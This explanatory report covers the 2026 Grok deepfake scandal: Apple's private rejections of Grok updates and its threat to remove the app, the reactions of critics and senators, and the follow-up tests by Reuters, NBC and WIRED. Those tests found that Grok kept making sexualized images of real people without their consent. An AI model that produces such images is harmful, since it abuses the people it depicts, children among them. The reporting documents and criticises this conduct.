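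In UltraViolet's press release, *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026), campaign director Jenna Sherman called the silence of Apple and Google "deafening". The letters came out on the day X announced its second round of restrictions, but the groups discussed only the paywall in their letter to Cook. Their criticism of X was already partly out of date, though their criticism of the Grok app still held. UltraViolet later took its campaign to state attorneys general with a coalition of 55 groups, as EPIC reported in May.

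### "Cowards"

Writers who cover Apple were harsher than the senators. In a column for The Verge headlined "Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards", Lopatto wrote that the two men were terrified of Musk. She asked how they could defend removing ICEBlock while carrying an app that had produced an undressed image of a woman ICE had shot dead in Minneapolis.

The blog Six Colors agreed with her in *Apple cowardly still has not pulled X and Grok* (2026). It noted that X was the top app in the store's News category and Grok was the third most popular free app. Apple's charts were therefore showing both apps to people browsing for apps during the scandal. Six Colors also doubted that customers could change Apple's mind, because too few would leave to affect its profits and the main alternative, Google, carried the same apps.

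Gruber disagreed with Lopatto about whom Cook and Pichai feared. In Daring Fireball's *‘Fuck You, Make Me’ Without Saying the Words* (2026), he argued that they feared President Trump, Musk's ally, and were right to. He wanted them to avoid all-out conflict with Trump but still remove the apps, explain which rules the apps had broken, and leave Musk and Trump to defend the images in public or in court. His model was Disney, which had resisted Trump's demand that it fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and had not provoked a lasting fight.

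Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, suggested another motive. Because xAI was already suing Apple over competition, Apple's lawyers might have advised against anything that looked like an attack on a rival. Heer called this the best argument he could imagine for Apple, but "a terrible argument". He concluded that society shouldn't rely on private companies to do the work of regulators and the police.

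These explanations are all guesses, since none of the writers had evidence of what Cook or Pichai was thinking. They took public silence to mean that the companies were doing nothing, which was wrong about Apple because it was pressing xAI in private that month. Gruber's criticism of Apple still applies, because he had asked for public enforcement. People whose pictures Grok had altered could not tell that Apple was doing anything, and other developers could not learn from the case what Apple would tolerate.

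### The case against removal

Musk said his critics wanted an excuse for censorship. He had some reason to be suspicious. The British government, which many people attack on X, was considering banning the site. The American senators were all Democrats, whose party Musk had campaigned against, and one of the 28 groups was #TeslaTakedown, a protest movement against his car company.

Even if some critics had bad motives, that wouldn't make the images acceptable. The senators asked for removal only until X fixed the problem, which X could have done by switching off one feature, without deleting any political posts. Azaleea Carlea, legal director of one of the groups behind the open letters, answered the free speech argument by saying that making such images is "technology-facilitated abuse". Her answer is most convincing for nudes and for any sexualized picture of a child. The law is less clear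 on bikini edits of adults, but Apple has never limited its rules to illegal content, and it bans pornography that is lawful in the United States.

The harm to lawful users is a more serious objection, at least for X. Most people on X had nothing to do with the images, and many use it to follow the news. If Apple had removed the app, new iPhone users would have had to use X in a browser, and existing users would have stopped getting updates, including security fixes. The senators and the advocacy groups asked for the same treatment of both apps, although Grok would have been much easier to replace. There were several other chatbots, but X had no real substitute because the people its users wanted to follow were on X.

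It would have been reasonable to remove Grok first and give X a short deadline for taking the image editor out of its app. But removing only Grok would have left X available, and the most visible abuse was taking place there. Apple has acted against a large social network before, though. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Tsai quotes, says Apple once blocked the Tumblr app because some Tumblr blogs contained adult content.

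The other practical objection to removal was that determined users could still use Grok in a browser. Apple can't review websites as it reviews apps, and few people would want it to.

Apple claims to have checked what is in its store, a claim it doesn't make about the web. When Musk accused it in August 2025 of favoring ChatGPT in its rankings, Apple answered that experts select its curated lists and that its goal is "safe discovery for users" (Fortune, 2025). In its statement on ICEBlock, Apple called the App Store "a safe and trusted place to discover apps". A company that makes these promises is responsible for what it offers in its store, even if people can find the same thing elsewhere.

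Apple had also used the browser argument to support removing an app. In 2019, it removed HKmap Live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police, and noted that people could still add the website to their home screens, according to Tsai. The website made that removal seem less drastic, and Apple could have made the same point about Grok.

Removal would probably have reduced the number of images as well. Many people seem to have made these images on a whim, and the reply bot's output fell after the paywall, which suggests that a small inconvenience deters some of them. Removal would have had a weaker effect than the paywall, though, because people who already had the apps would have kept them.

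### What Apple and Google said

Neither company publicly answered the senators' letter when it came out. Neither immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, and Six Colors had seen no statement from Apple or Cook several days into the scandal. Apple replied to the senators privately, in the letter that became public in April.

Less is known about Google's response than Apple's, and no account has emerged of whether Google answered the senators, warned xAI or examined the apps under its child safety rule. Both apps were still in its store when the advocacy groups wrote to Pichai on 14 January. Google may have negotiated in private as Apple did, or it may have done nothing. Later attention to Apple has somewhat obscured this gap, even though the senators addressed both companies and the rule they quoted from Google was more explicit.

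## Apple's private warning, the rejected updates and the approval

Apple answered the three senators on 30 January 2026, a week after their deadline, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. By then Apple had rejected Grok, threatened to remove it and finally approved it, all without saying so publicly. The senators had asked for at least a temporary removal "pending a full investigation", as quoted by MacTech, but Apple had kept both apps in the store while it dealt with xAI.

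Apple may have replied late on purpose, though this is only a guess because the date of the approval isn't public. If it had replied a week earlier, it might have had to tell the senators that Grok was still breaking its rules.

### What Apple told the senators

Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after it received complaints and saw news coverage, 9to5Mac reported. Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines and told the developers to draw up a plan to improve content moderation. xAI then submitted an update to the Grok app, but Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".

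Apple then reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok "remained out of compliance", so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After further discussion and changes, Apple found that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

| Stage | Grok app | X app |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's initial finding | In violation | In violation |
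| First update | Rejected | None reported |
| Next submissions | Rejected, with a warning of removal | Passed |
| Later submission | Approved | None reported |

Apple's own words are available only for the later part of this sequence. The outlets reproduce two passages from the letter, one about the round in which X passed and Grok failed and one about the approval, and 9to5Mac shows that text was omitted between them. The earlier steps come from NBC's summary of the letter. iDrop News, in *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, presents the sentence about complaints and news coverage as Apple's own, but a journalist almost certainly wrote it, because it calls Apple "it" and refers to "the scandal", while Apple writes "we" in the two quoted passages. The source of the phrase about changes that "didn't go far enough" is less clear, because MacRumors attributes it to Apple and 9to5Mac only to NBC's report.

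This is also Apple's account of a dispute in which it was involved. Apple was writing to senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem, so it had a reason to present itself as firm, and the outlets that covered the letter quote none of the messages between Apple and xAI. Still, the basic sequence of events is probably right. Apple would have taken a big risk by inventing rejections in a letter to three senators, and X's statement after NBC's report, as MacRumors reproduces it, didn't dispute Apple's account.

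### One rejection or two

Outlets that worked from the same NBC report disagree about how many times Apple rejected Grok. The Next Web writes at the top of its article that "only a second submission passed", which would mean a single rejection. MacRumors also describes one rejection and links the threat of removal to it. 9to5Mac and PhoneArena's *Apple secretly threatened to ban Grok from the App Store* describe two.

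Apple's wording supports two rejections. Apple wrote that it reviewed "the next submissions made by the developers" and then rejected Grok with the warning. "Next" implies an earlier submission, and the only one anyone describes is the Grok update that Apple had found insufficient. The Next Web describes both rejections further down in its article, so the line at the top looks like an editing slip.

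Grok therefore passed on its third attempt at the earliest. It may have needed more attempts, since Apple didn't number the "latest submission" and its "further engagement" with the developer could have included another failed version.

According to the fuller accounts, Apple rejected xAI's first fix and threatened removal only when another one failed. MacRumors miscounts the rejections and has Apple making the threat as soon as the first fix fell short, which makes Apple look less patient. The threat was also less definite than some of the coverage suggested. Apple said Grok "could" be removed without further changes, while MacRumors wrote that it "would be removed", and the quoted passages give no deadline.

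### When Apple made the threat

The quoted passages don't date any of these steps. The trend began in the last days of December, so Apple is unlikely to have seen coverage of it much before the new year, and on 30 January Apple described the approval as already done. Its first contact, the demand for a plan and at least three versions of Grok therefore all came within about a month. Apple reviews most submissions within a day, so the reviews may have taken little of that time.

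Apple probably threatened to remove Grok after X's second set of restrictions, which X announced on 14 January, took effect. In the same round of review, Apple approved X, finding that it had "substantially resolved" its violations. That finding is hard to reconcile with an earlier date, because until the restrictions took effect, paying subscribers could still publicly ask the reply bot to undress strangers, which was what the complaints were about.

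X more likely passed Apple's review after tightening the reply bot, around 14 January or later. Apple's threat to remove Grok would then date from the same period, by which time xAI had already imposed, or was about to announce, all the restrictions it made public that month. This assumes Apple applied a reasonably strict standard to X. If Apple passed X for promising to improve, the threat could have come earlier.

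### Whether Apple caused xAI's restrictions

MacRumors wrote that Apple "was in fact the instigator of the changes" to Grok in January. 9to5Mac wrote only that the details in the letter "help explain" the changes.

MacRumors can be right about all the changes only if Apple contacted xAI before 9 January, when X limited the reply bot's images to subscribers. Apple may well have done so, since the story was already widely reported, but the quoted passages don't show it, and the threat of removal probably came too late to explain the paywall. Apple also doesn't claim credit in those passages for the paywall or for the ban on editing real people into revealing clothes. If it had brought about these changes, saying so would have been an easy way to answer the senators' criticism. This is only weak evidence against MacRumors, because Apple may have said more in unquoted parts of the letter.

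The restrictions don't look much like a response to Apple. Apple had asked for better moderation, but the paywall changed only who could use the reply bot's image editor, not what it would do for them. Apple's rules make no exception for paying customers. The geoblock of 14 January looks much more like a response to governments, because it applied only where the images were illegal, while Apple also bans a lot of legal material.

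Both announcements also left out the Grok app, which Apple later rejected and threatened to remove. That omission would be odd if xAI had been responding mainly to Apple's complaints.

The worldwide ban on using the reply bot to edit real people into revealing clothes is the measure most likely to reflect Apple's influence. It went further than the law required in many places, and the risk of losing iPhone customers gave xAI a good reason to adopt it. But Indonesia and Malaysia had also just blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, India, France and the EU were pressing X. A single global rule would have been a simple way to answer several governments at once.

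Indonesia and Malaysia had also gone further than Apple ever did by blocking access to Grok, while Apple only warned that it might stop new downloads. But Apple could act within a day in nearly every country where xAI had iPhone customers, while regulators can take months to reach a decision. It's reasonable to think that xAI took Apple very seriously, but we can't tell from that which changes it made in response to Apple.

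On 26 January, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026) added to the pressure by announcing that a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general was demanding further action. In *As 37 US states respond to Grok CSAM problem*, 9to5Mac counted at least 37 attorneys general responding to Grok in some way and complained that Apple and Google had ignored requests to remove the apps. The higher number probably includes officials who acted separately, as California's attorney general had.

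According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the group asked xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of creating nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, eliminate the images that already existed, and take action against users who had generated illegal content. The group also asked how xAI would let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content.

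This letter came too late to have prompted either of the January announcements, but xAI may still have been fixing the Grok app when it arrived. X later added a setting that lets people block Grok from editing the photos they post, according to iDrop News. The setting is close to the attorneys general's last request, and Apple's reported demands included nothing like it.

Apple has a much better claim to have caused the changes xAI made to the Grok app between the threat and the approval. It told xAI that the app still broke the rules and what might happen if it continued to, and xAI then changed the app until Apple accepted it. Apple wasn't alone in pressing xAI, since California's cease-and-desist letter also covered the app, but Apple decided whether xAI could release its next version. The quoted passages don't describe xAI's changes.

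iDrop News doubts that xAI's measures achieved much at all, whoever prompted them. It argues that the flood of images slowed mainly because the novelty had worn off. Boredom may account for part of the fall in numbers, but it doesn't easily explain why the sexualized share of the reply bot's images fell so sharply too.

### Why X passed and Grok did not

Apple's split decision is puzzling because X contains Grok. An iPhone owner could ask for an image in the X app's Grok tab much as in the standalone Grok app. MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) specifies that Apple found the standalone app out of compliance.

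Apple reviews apps, not the AI models behind them. In January, xAI set different limits for the same image generator in different products. Both rounds of restrictions it announced applied to X but not to the Grok app. The simplest explanation for Apple's decision is that xAI had fixed more of the problem in X.

The second announcement left gaps in X's "Edit image" button and Grok tab. xAI may have closed them before Apple reviewed X. If it hadn't, Apple either didn't try those features or decided the remaining gaps were tolerable, which the word "substantially" in its verdict would allow.

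Although X had caused the public scandal, the Grok app probably violated guideline 1.1.4, Apple's ban on pornography, more seriously. Its images were far more explicit than those made by X's reply bot.

xAI also had more to lose by fixing the Grok app, because it had to limit something it had promoted, whereas on X it only had to restrict an editing feature that was a few weeks old. According to iDrop News, Mati Roy, a former project lead at xAI, boasted in a post he later deleted that videos from Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, "have a spicy mode that can do nudity". xAI may have tried to keep as much of this as Apple would allow, which would help explain why its first two attempts failed.

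Apple's decision may also have depended on which guideline it applied, and news reports differ on this. The Next Web links the violations to the ban on "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, the general wording of guideline 1.1. In June, MacRumors linked the threat to guideline 1.2, which covers user-generated content. Apple's demand for a moderation plan fits 1.2 better. X already had the reporting and blocking tools that 1.2 requires, so it would have had less to add under that rule. If Apple relied on 1.1, those tools would have mattered less than the images Grok produced.

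The state of the two apps is enough to explain the result. A more cynical explanation is that Apple didn't want to remove X, because removing a major social network would have started a much bigger fight than removing a chatbot. The only threat of removal in the quoted passages concerns Grok, which Apple could more easily have done without, but nothing in those passages shows that the prospect of a bigger fight influenced Apple.

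Apple also had a reason to be careful with Grok. X and xAI were suing it at the time and accused it, among other things, of dragging out its reviews of Grok, which Apple denied (Leeman, *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*). xAI dropped its claims against Apple in September (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). But in January, xAI's lawyers could still try to use any rejection of Grok, so Apple is unlikely to have rejected the app twice without being confident of its reasons.

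### What "substantially improved" meant

Apple approved both apps, but it said that X had "substantially resolved its violations" and that Grok had only "substantially improved". When Apple rejected Grok the second time, it had asked for changes "to remedy the violation". An app as bad as Grok was in early January could improve a great deal without remedying its violation.

The senators had asked Apple to enforce its rules, and the clearest answer would have been that Grok now complied with them. Apple doesn't say this in the passages that the outlets quote, though it may simply have varied the wording.

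Some qualification was probably unavoidable, because people keep finding new ways to word a request and Apple couldn't have been sure that Grok would never again undress someone. The attorneys general wanted xAI to ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of making such images, a much stricter standard and perhaps an impossible one. Apple could still have set a measurable standard below that, such as requiring Grok to refuse nearly all of a fixed set of requests to undress adults, and every such request involving a child. No threshold of this kind appears in the quoted passages, though Apple may have used one.

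The quoted passages don't describe Apple's tests either, and the results would have depended heavily on how Apple ran them. Because of X's geoblock, a reviewer in a country that bans these images could have seen a stricter Grok than a reviewer elsewhere. Free and paying accounts had different access to the reply bot, and Grok could respond differently to a photo of a real person than to a written description of an imaginary one. Reporters had found the gaps in xAI's restrictions within a day by trying several products and accounts, but it isn't clear whether Apple's reviewers were as thorough.

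Even less is public about the moderation plan Apple demanded. The outlets report the demand and then the app updates, but they don't describe a plan or confirm that xAI delivered one. If xAI promised to keep certain filters in place or to report failures to Apple, those promises would have continued to apply between app updates, when App Review has nothing to check. If the plan was only a list of fixes for the next version, Apple had little to hold xAI to once it had approved that version.

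Apple's account, as quoted, ends with the approval and doesn't mention any later tests of Grok, or whether the threat of removal still stood if the app got worse again. In November 2026, the same three senators wrote to Apple about the spread of nudify apps and questioned its ability to "monitor apps after approval", according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). They were mostly concerned with apps that add undressing tools after passing review, but Apple needs the same monitoring to check on Grok. Apple still offered Grok in its store in early December, as UltraViolet's campaign director complained in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026).

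## The letter becomes public in April 2026

NBC News reported on Apple's letter on Tuesday, 14 April 2026, more than ten weeks after Apple had sent it. The outlets that followed up the story don't say who gave NBC a copy. Neither Apple nor the senators had released the letter, as iDrop News pointed out. The senators had publicly warned Apple against "turning a blind eye" in a January letter quoted by Senator Wyden's office. It isn't known why they didn't release Apple's answer.

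The report showed that critics had been wrong to take Apple's public silence in January for inaction. But the letter also weakened the best excuse Apple's defenders had until then, that the company might still be deciding whether Grok broke its rules. Apple had found both X and Grok in violation and had kept offering them. It may already have reached that finding when Six Colors complained in January that Grok was the third most popular free app in the store.

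heise's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*, from the German technology publisher, adds a detail about what Apple got in return. It reports that xAI promised Apple restrictions on image editing and stronger access controls. That could be a glimpse of the moderation plan Apple had demanded. It is also a fair description of what X announced publicly in January, so heise may have inferred the promise from the announcements.

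Social Media Today, a trade site, went further and wrote that Musk "must have got the call from Apple" in mid-January and then changed course. The date is plausible, but the site was guessing about the call and its effect on Musk.

### Reactions to the disclosure

The same day, NBC published a second report, on sexualized images that Grok was still producing, and X posted a statement that began "We strictly prohibit users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes". The statement seems to respond to that report rather than to Apple's letter, since it didn't mention Apple. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* links it to the report, but MacRumors printed it under the news of the letter, which makes it look like a reply to Apple. X's failure to dispute Apple's account is therefore weak evidence that X agreed with it.

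X also said that it prohibits people from using its tools "to undress real people". This is narrower than its January promise that the reply bot would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. A fake picture of a singer in a towel is arguably neither explicit nor a case of undressing someone. X may only have been summarizing its policy, but its statement left out images of real people in revealing clothing, which had caused most of the trouble.

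The Next Web attributes the same words to xAI, which doesn't seem to have commented separately on Apple's threat. Apple doesn't seem to have said anything publicly beyond its letter. None of the three senators is known to have commented in April.

Writers who cover Apple gave it a little credit. iDrop News conceded that the company hadn't ignored the problem but called its response "rather timid". PhoneArena wrote that the private pressure "counts for something" but that keeping it secret looked "more like damage control than accountability". AppleInsider wrote that Apple had made "a conscious choice" to let the apps keep operating.

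MacDailyNews, whose writers say they use Grok daily and recommend it, was much happier with the outcome. It saw the episode as evidence that negotiation and repeated fixes can work better than bans. It also argued that Grok attracted so much attention partly because of Musk's politics.

The advocacy groups didn't respond directly to the disclosure, but it clearly hadn't satisfied them. In May, a coalition organized by UltraViolet wrote to state attorneys general, asking them to take legal action against the app stores. Jenna Sherman, UltraViolet's campaign director, said the stores were "actively directing users" to nudify apps through advertising and algorithms. EPIC, which joined the coalition, called Grok "the most infamous example" in its announcement of the coalition's letter. By December, Sherman had written that real accountability "must come from outside the industry", and more than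 12,000 people had signed a second appeal to the attorneys general.

### The charge of special treatment

AppleInsider claimed that Apple would have removed any other developer's app "without question" for the same content. heise reported that critics thought Apple would have been stricter with a startup or a lone programmer. A reader commenting on MacRumors' article was more specific, writing that Apple would have pulled a small developer's app first and let it back only after a fix. The reader also quoted Tim Cook's statement to a congressional hearing in 2020, "We treat every developer the same."

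It is more useful to compare Apple's handling of Grok with its handling of other apps that people could already download when it learned of serious problems with them. Apple usually rejects an app until the developer fixes it, but most of those rejections stop a problem before it reaches the store, and Grok was already available there.

| App | Problem | What Apple did |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram, 2018 | Child sexual abuse material | Removed it, then restored it within about a day |
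| Tumblr, 2018 | Child sexual abuse material | Removed it, then restored it about a month later |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2019 | Posts offering domestic workers for sale | Threatened removal in private and never removed them |
| Parler, 2021 | Posts encouraging violence | Gave it 24 hours, removed it, and restored it four months later |
| At least 28 small deepfake apps, 2026 | AI-made sexual images | Removed them after an outside report |
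| Grok, 2026 | Sexual deepfakes, some of children | Rejected updates, threatened removal in private and never removed it |

Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, is the closest match. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple gave Parler a day to submit a plan for improving its moderation, the same kind of plan it later asked xAI for. Apple found the answer inadequate. Even though Parler was at the top of the free app chart, Apple suspended it and said so publicly. Apple gave xAI weeks to comply and allowed it at least two failed updates.

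Apple had reason to hurry with Parler, since people feared more violence before Joe Biden's inauguration that month. But Grok was also urgent, because it was producing new sexualized pictures of children while Apple waited for xAI to fix it.

Apple removed Telegram and Tumblr before discussing their readmission, even though Telegram had well over 100 million users and Tumblr belonged to Verizon, one of America's largest telecommunications companies. The MacRumors reader expected Apple to treat only small developers this way.

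The case of Facebook and Instagram looks much more like Grok's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal Facebook documents, that Apple had threatened two years earlier to remove both apps after the BBC found people using them to sell domestic workers in the Gulf. Facebook took down the offending material, and the public didn't learn of the threat until the Journal's report. heise mentions that people have long suspected Apple of going easy on Meta, Facebook's owner.

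AppleInsider's "without question" is wrong about small developers, at least those whose apps nobody had reported. They could evidently break the rules for quite a while. The 28 deepfake apps stayed in the store until an outside report embarrassed Apple into acting. On 1 April, two weeks before the disclosure, Senator Ossoff's office was still asking Apple about nudify apps reportedly on sale there. In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several of them (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). It removed 19 more after another outside investigation, which AppleInsider described in November (*Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026).

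Once someone looked at these apps, though, Apple usually removed them, and this part of the charge is better supported. Apple told CNBC in January that it had readmitted two of the 28 after their developers submitted corrected versions, which is what the MacRumors reader described. It also said it had warned the developers of some other apps that they risked removal, so even small developers sometimes got a warning first.

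Many of the small apps also differed from Grok because they existed mainly to undress people or hid that function from Apple's reviewers. Negotiating with a developer who has built a nudify app and lied about it makes little sense. A fairer comparison would be a small, general-purpose chatbot that openly offered an image editor and had the same flaw, but no documented case quite fits. heise cites Apple's refusal to approve updates to apps that write software from a user's description, but that doesn't show harsher treatment, because Apple used the same sanction on Grok.

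Apple has removed large apps over their content and let small ones stay up, so size alone doesn't explain its decisions. But xAI got more time than Parler, Tumblr or Telegram for a problem at least as serious, and Apple hasn't publicly explained why.

### Arguments for and against acting in private

The best argument for Apple's method is speed. Within about a month of the surge, xAI had changed the Grok app enough for Apple to approve it. Public authorities mostly took much longer. Virginia and Oregon, for example, sued SpaceX over Grok's images only in November, as Sherman noted. Apple also did this without taking the chatbot away from people who used it for ordinary things.

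A private threat may also have been easier for Musk to accept. He was already calling his critics' complaints an "excuse for censorship", and a public ultimatum from Apple would have given him a chance to turn a dispute about filters into one about free speech. In private, he could give way without appearing to back down. This is speculation about Musk's temperament, but people often negotiate privately for this reason.

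Removal can also push a company into an overly broad fix. Apple removed Tumblr over illegal images of children, but before the app returned to the store, Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content. Many artists and others who had posted lawful material there lost their audience.

MacDailyNews goes too far when it treats Grok's approval as proof that negotiation worked. Apple made the demand and decided that the result was good enough, and nobody outside the company could check. NBC was still finding sexualized images of real people on the day the letter came out. Removal has also gotten results, since Parler and Tumblr changed their moderation after Apple removed them.

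The secrecy hurt the people in the pictures most. A woman who found a fake of herself in January could not know that Apple had already decided the app broke its rules, so she couldn't cite that finding in a complaint to xAI or the police. Parents deciding whether to let a teenager install Grok saw an ordinary App Store listing, and might have decided differently if they had known that Apple was threatening to remove the app.

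Other developers also needed to know how much protection Apple requires for an image generator, since many were adding one to their apps in 2026. Apple had just worked this out in a hard case, but it told only xAI. Developers who wanted to follow the rules had to guess, and any who later received a harsher decision could not cite Grok as a precedent. Apple's annual transparency report won't help, because it gives totals without naming apps, and Grok's two rejections will presumably be counted among some two million others.

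Acting in private also made the threat easier for Apple to abandon. If Apple had announced a deadline and let it pass, everyone would have noticed. In private it could keep extending the talks without hurting its reputation, and xAI's managers may have realized this. A public threat might therefore have been more credible, but it would also have made it harder for either side to compromise.

A PhoneArena reader poll included a middle option of giving the developer a deadline but making the process public. Only two of the 15 voters chose it, and none chose private talks, but 15 votes are too few to mean anything. It is still a good idea, and Apple had done roughly that with Parler.

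Apple could also have kept the talks private and published the outcome. Secrecy may help get a developer to cooperate, but the case for it is much weaker once the developer has done so. By 30 January Apple had approved Grok and written its account for the senators. It could have released that account the same day, perhaps with a description of what it had tested. Apple's silence in January is defensible, but it's much harder to see what the public gained from the ten weeks of silence that followed.

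### Why Apple held back

The explanation with the most evidence is that Apple was following its usual practice. It normally deals with violations by rejecting a submission and waiting for a better one, and it had also threatened Facebook privately. This doesn't explain Apple's silence, however, because the company commented publicly when it removed Parler and ICEBlock.

Litigation could explain why Apple was both patient and silent. Musk had accused Apple of an "unequivocal antitrust violation" in August 2025, as Fortune reported, and Apple had answered that its store was "designed to be fair and free of bias". X and xAI then sued, partly over what they called slow reviews of Grok. Removing the app would have strengthened that complaint, and companies seldom discuss an opponent in public during a lawsuit. But the only evidence for this explanation is the timing, and the suit evidently didn't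 stop Apple from enforcing its rules altogether. Apple rejected Grok twice while the suit was pending, which delayed the app's updates and so came close to what xAI was complaining about.

AppleInsider suspects that politics played a part, and cites Musk's influence in government as well as his money. Six Colors had pointed out in January that the Trump administration once employed Musk. Apple's removal of ICEBlock on the day the Justice Department demanded it is good evidence that Apple listens to this administration. But no official is known to have asked Apple to spare Grok, and all the known political pressure came from people who wanted Apple to be stricter. Apple may have feared a reaction from the White House even if nobody threatened one, but that is conjecture.

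Money is another possible motive. Sherman cites a Tech Transparency Project investigation that put Apple's and Google's combined revenue from nudify apps at $3.9 billion, and she counts Grok as one of these apps. If the total includes general chatbots, much of it may come from customers who never used them to make nude images of anyone. The figure doesn't show how much Apple earned from Grok or that the income affected its decision.

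The remaining explanation is size. Social Media Today puts X at more than 500 million active users, which is a good reason for Apple to have hesitated over removing X. It explains much less about Grok, the app Apple threatened, because removing Grok would have left X and its Grok tab untouched. Apple might have worried that Musk would treat an attack on one app as an attack on both, but there's no direct evidence of that either.

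## What Grok still produced after Apple approved it

By 30 January 2026, Apple had decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved its update. Reuters, NBC News and WIRED checked what Grok was still producing and published their results in February, April and June. All three found sexualized pictures of real people, although Grok was producing fewer than during the surge in early January.

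### Reuters' requests to Grok

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other. They asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't agreed to the edits. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round, between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, on 27 and 28 January.

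The drop between the rounds may mean little. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the difference was random. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear at least one time in ten even if Grok hadn't changed. The gap is even weaker evidence of improvement because some of the 98 requests followed earlier ones in the same conversation, so they weren't fully independent.

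In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they wanted the picture to degrade the person. These counts cover only requests that Grok granted despite the warnings. They don't show whether the warnings made it more careful, because that depends on how often it refused such requests.

Grok explicitly refused only seven of the 24 requests that failed, with a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases it didn't respond, showed a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. Some of those failures may have been technical faults, so Grok may have identified fewer than 24 requests as abusive.

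Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to make any images. ChatGPT and Gemini are also general-purpose chatbots in the App Store, so Apple could have asked xAI to meet a standard that its competitors already met.

The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts, and Grok didn't produce any, so the pictures probably fell outside guideline 1.1.4, Apple's ban on pornography. Guideline 1.1.1, which covers content likely to humiliate a targeted individual, fits them much better, since some of the reporters had told Grok that the pictures were meant to humiliate.

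Reuters published its findings in February, but its reporters made all their requests before Apple wrote to the senators. Apple may still have been rejecting Grok during the first round. The second round ended two days before Apple said it had already approved Grok. If Apple had approved Grok by the end of that round, it did so while Grok was still granting two thirds of these requests. If Apple approved it on 29 or 30 January, the Reuters result would be out of date only if xAI had improved Grok a lot in those two days.

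xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions about the results. It repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

### NBC's search of public posts

NBC reviewed public posts on X from roughly the month before 14 April. NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, quotes NBC as finding "dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos depicting real people". Many showed female pop stars or actors, whom users had put in towels, sports bras, bunny costumes or skintight superhero outfits. According to 9to5Mac, NBC also reported far fewer such images than in January and said that only some users were still getting around the restrictions.

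The reporters found dozens of sexual deepfakes, though the total on X may have been much higher. But in early January, nobody needed to search for them because the reply bot was posting thousands an hour.

The pictures were also mild compared with what Grok's app and website could make in January. A towel is revealing clothing by any ordinary definition, so the edits showing women in towels broke X's January promise if the reply bot made them. Whether a sports bra or a superhero outfit counts as revealing is more arguable. The outlets that followed up NBC's report don't say which Grok product made the pictures, and a user could have made one in the Grok app and posted it on X.

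### WIRED's review of shared links

In June, WIRED examined pictures and videos that people had made with Grok Imagine and shared through public links on Grok's website. WIRED, as quoted by Social Media Today, reviewed hundreds of these links and found that dozens led to sexualized material, some of it made without the subject's consent.

This material was much more explicit than the images in the other two investigations. IBTimes UK reports that it included full nudity, sexual acts and scenes of women held captive, and depicted celebrities and at least one politician, US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of it was animated or obviously artificial, and some was photorealistic. WIRED also found explicit videos of women who seemed to be invented, which are a separate category because xAI allows some sexual content about imaginary adults.

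WIRED couldn't tell when the files were made, because Grok's website doesn't show dates. Some links had appeared on X only days earlier, but users can post old pictures. Some of the files could therefore predate Apple's approval, although they were still online more than four months after it.

xAI and X didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the images and videos soon disappeared from Grok's website, and X took down the posts that linked to them. The companies could evidently remove this material quickly once a reporter had pointed it out. They hadn't found it themselves, even though xAI had told Canada's privacy commissioner that it was checking social media sites for such content.

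WIRED also tried other companies' products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked its requests. Gemini, which had a clean record in Reuters' tests, refused one request and granted another.

Researchers told WIRED that xAI's filters seemed to have reduced how often Grok undressed real people in images, and that fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation, which suggests that the filters were hindering them.

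### Why the results don't form a trend

The three news organizations measured different things, so their findings of 67% in January, dozens of images in April and dozens more in June do not form a single record of Grok's progress.

| | Reuters | NBC | WIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reporters examined | Their own requests to Grok | Public posts on X | Public links on Grok's website |
| When | 14–16 and 27–28 January | About a month to mid-April | June; age of the files unknown |
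| Result | 45 of 55 requests granted, then 29 of 43 | Dozens of images and videos | Dozens among hundreds of links |
| Typical content | Provocative or humiliating poses, no full nudity | Revealing or tight clothing | Included nudity and sex acts |
| Can't show | How often ordinary users ask | How many such images exist | What share of Grok's output is sexual |

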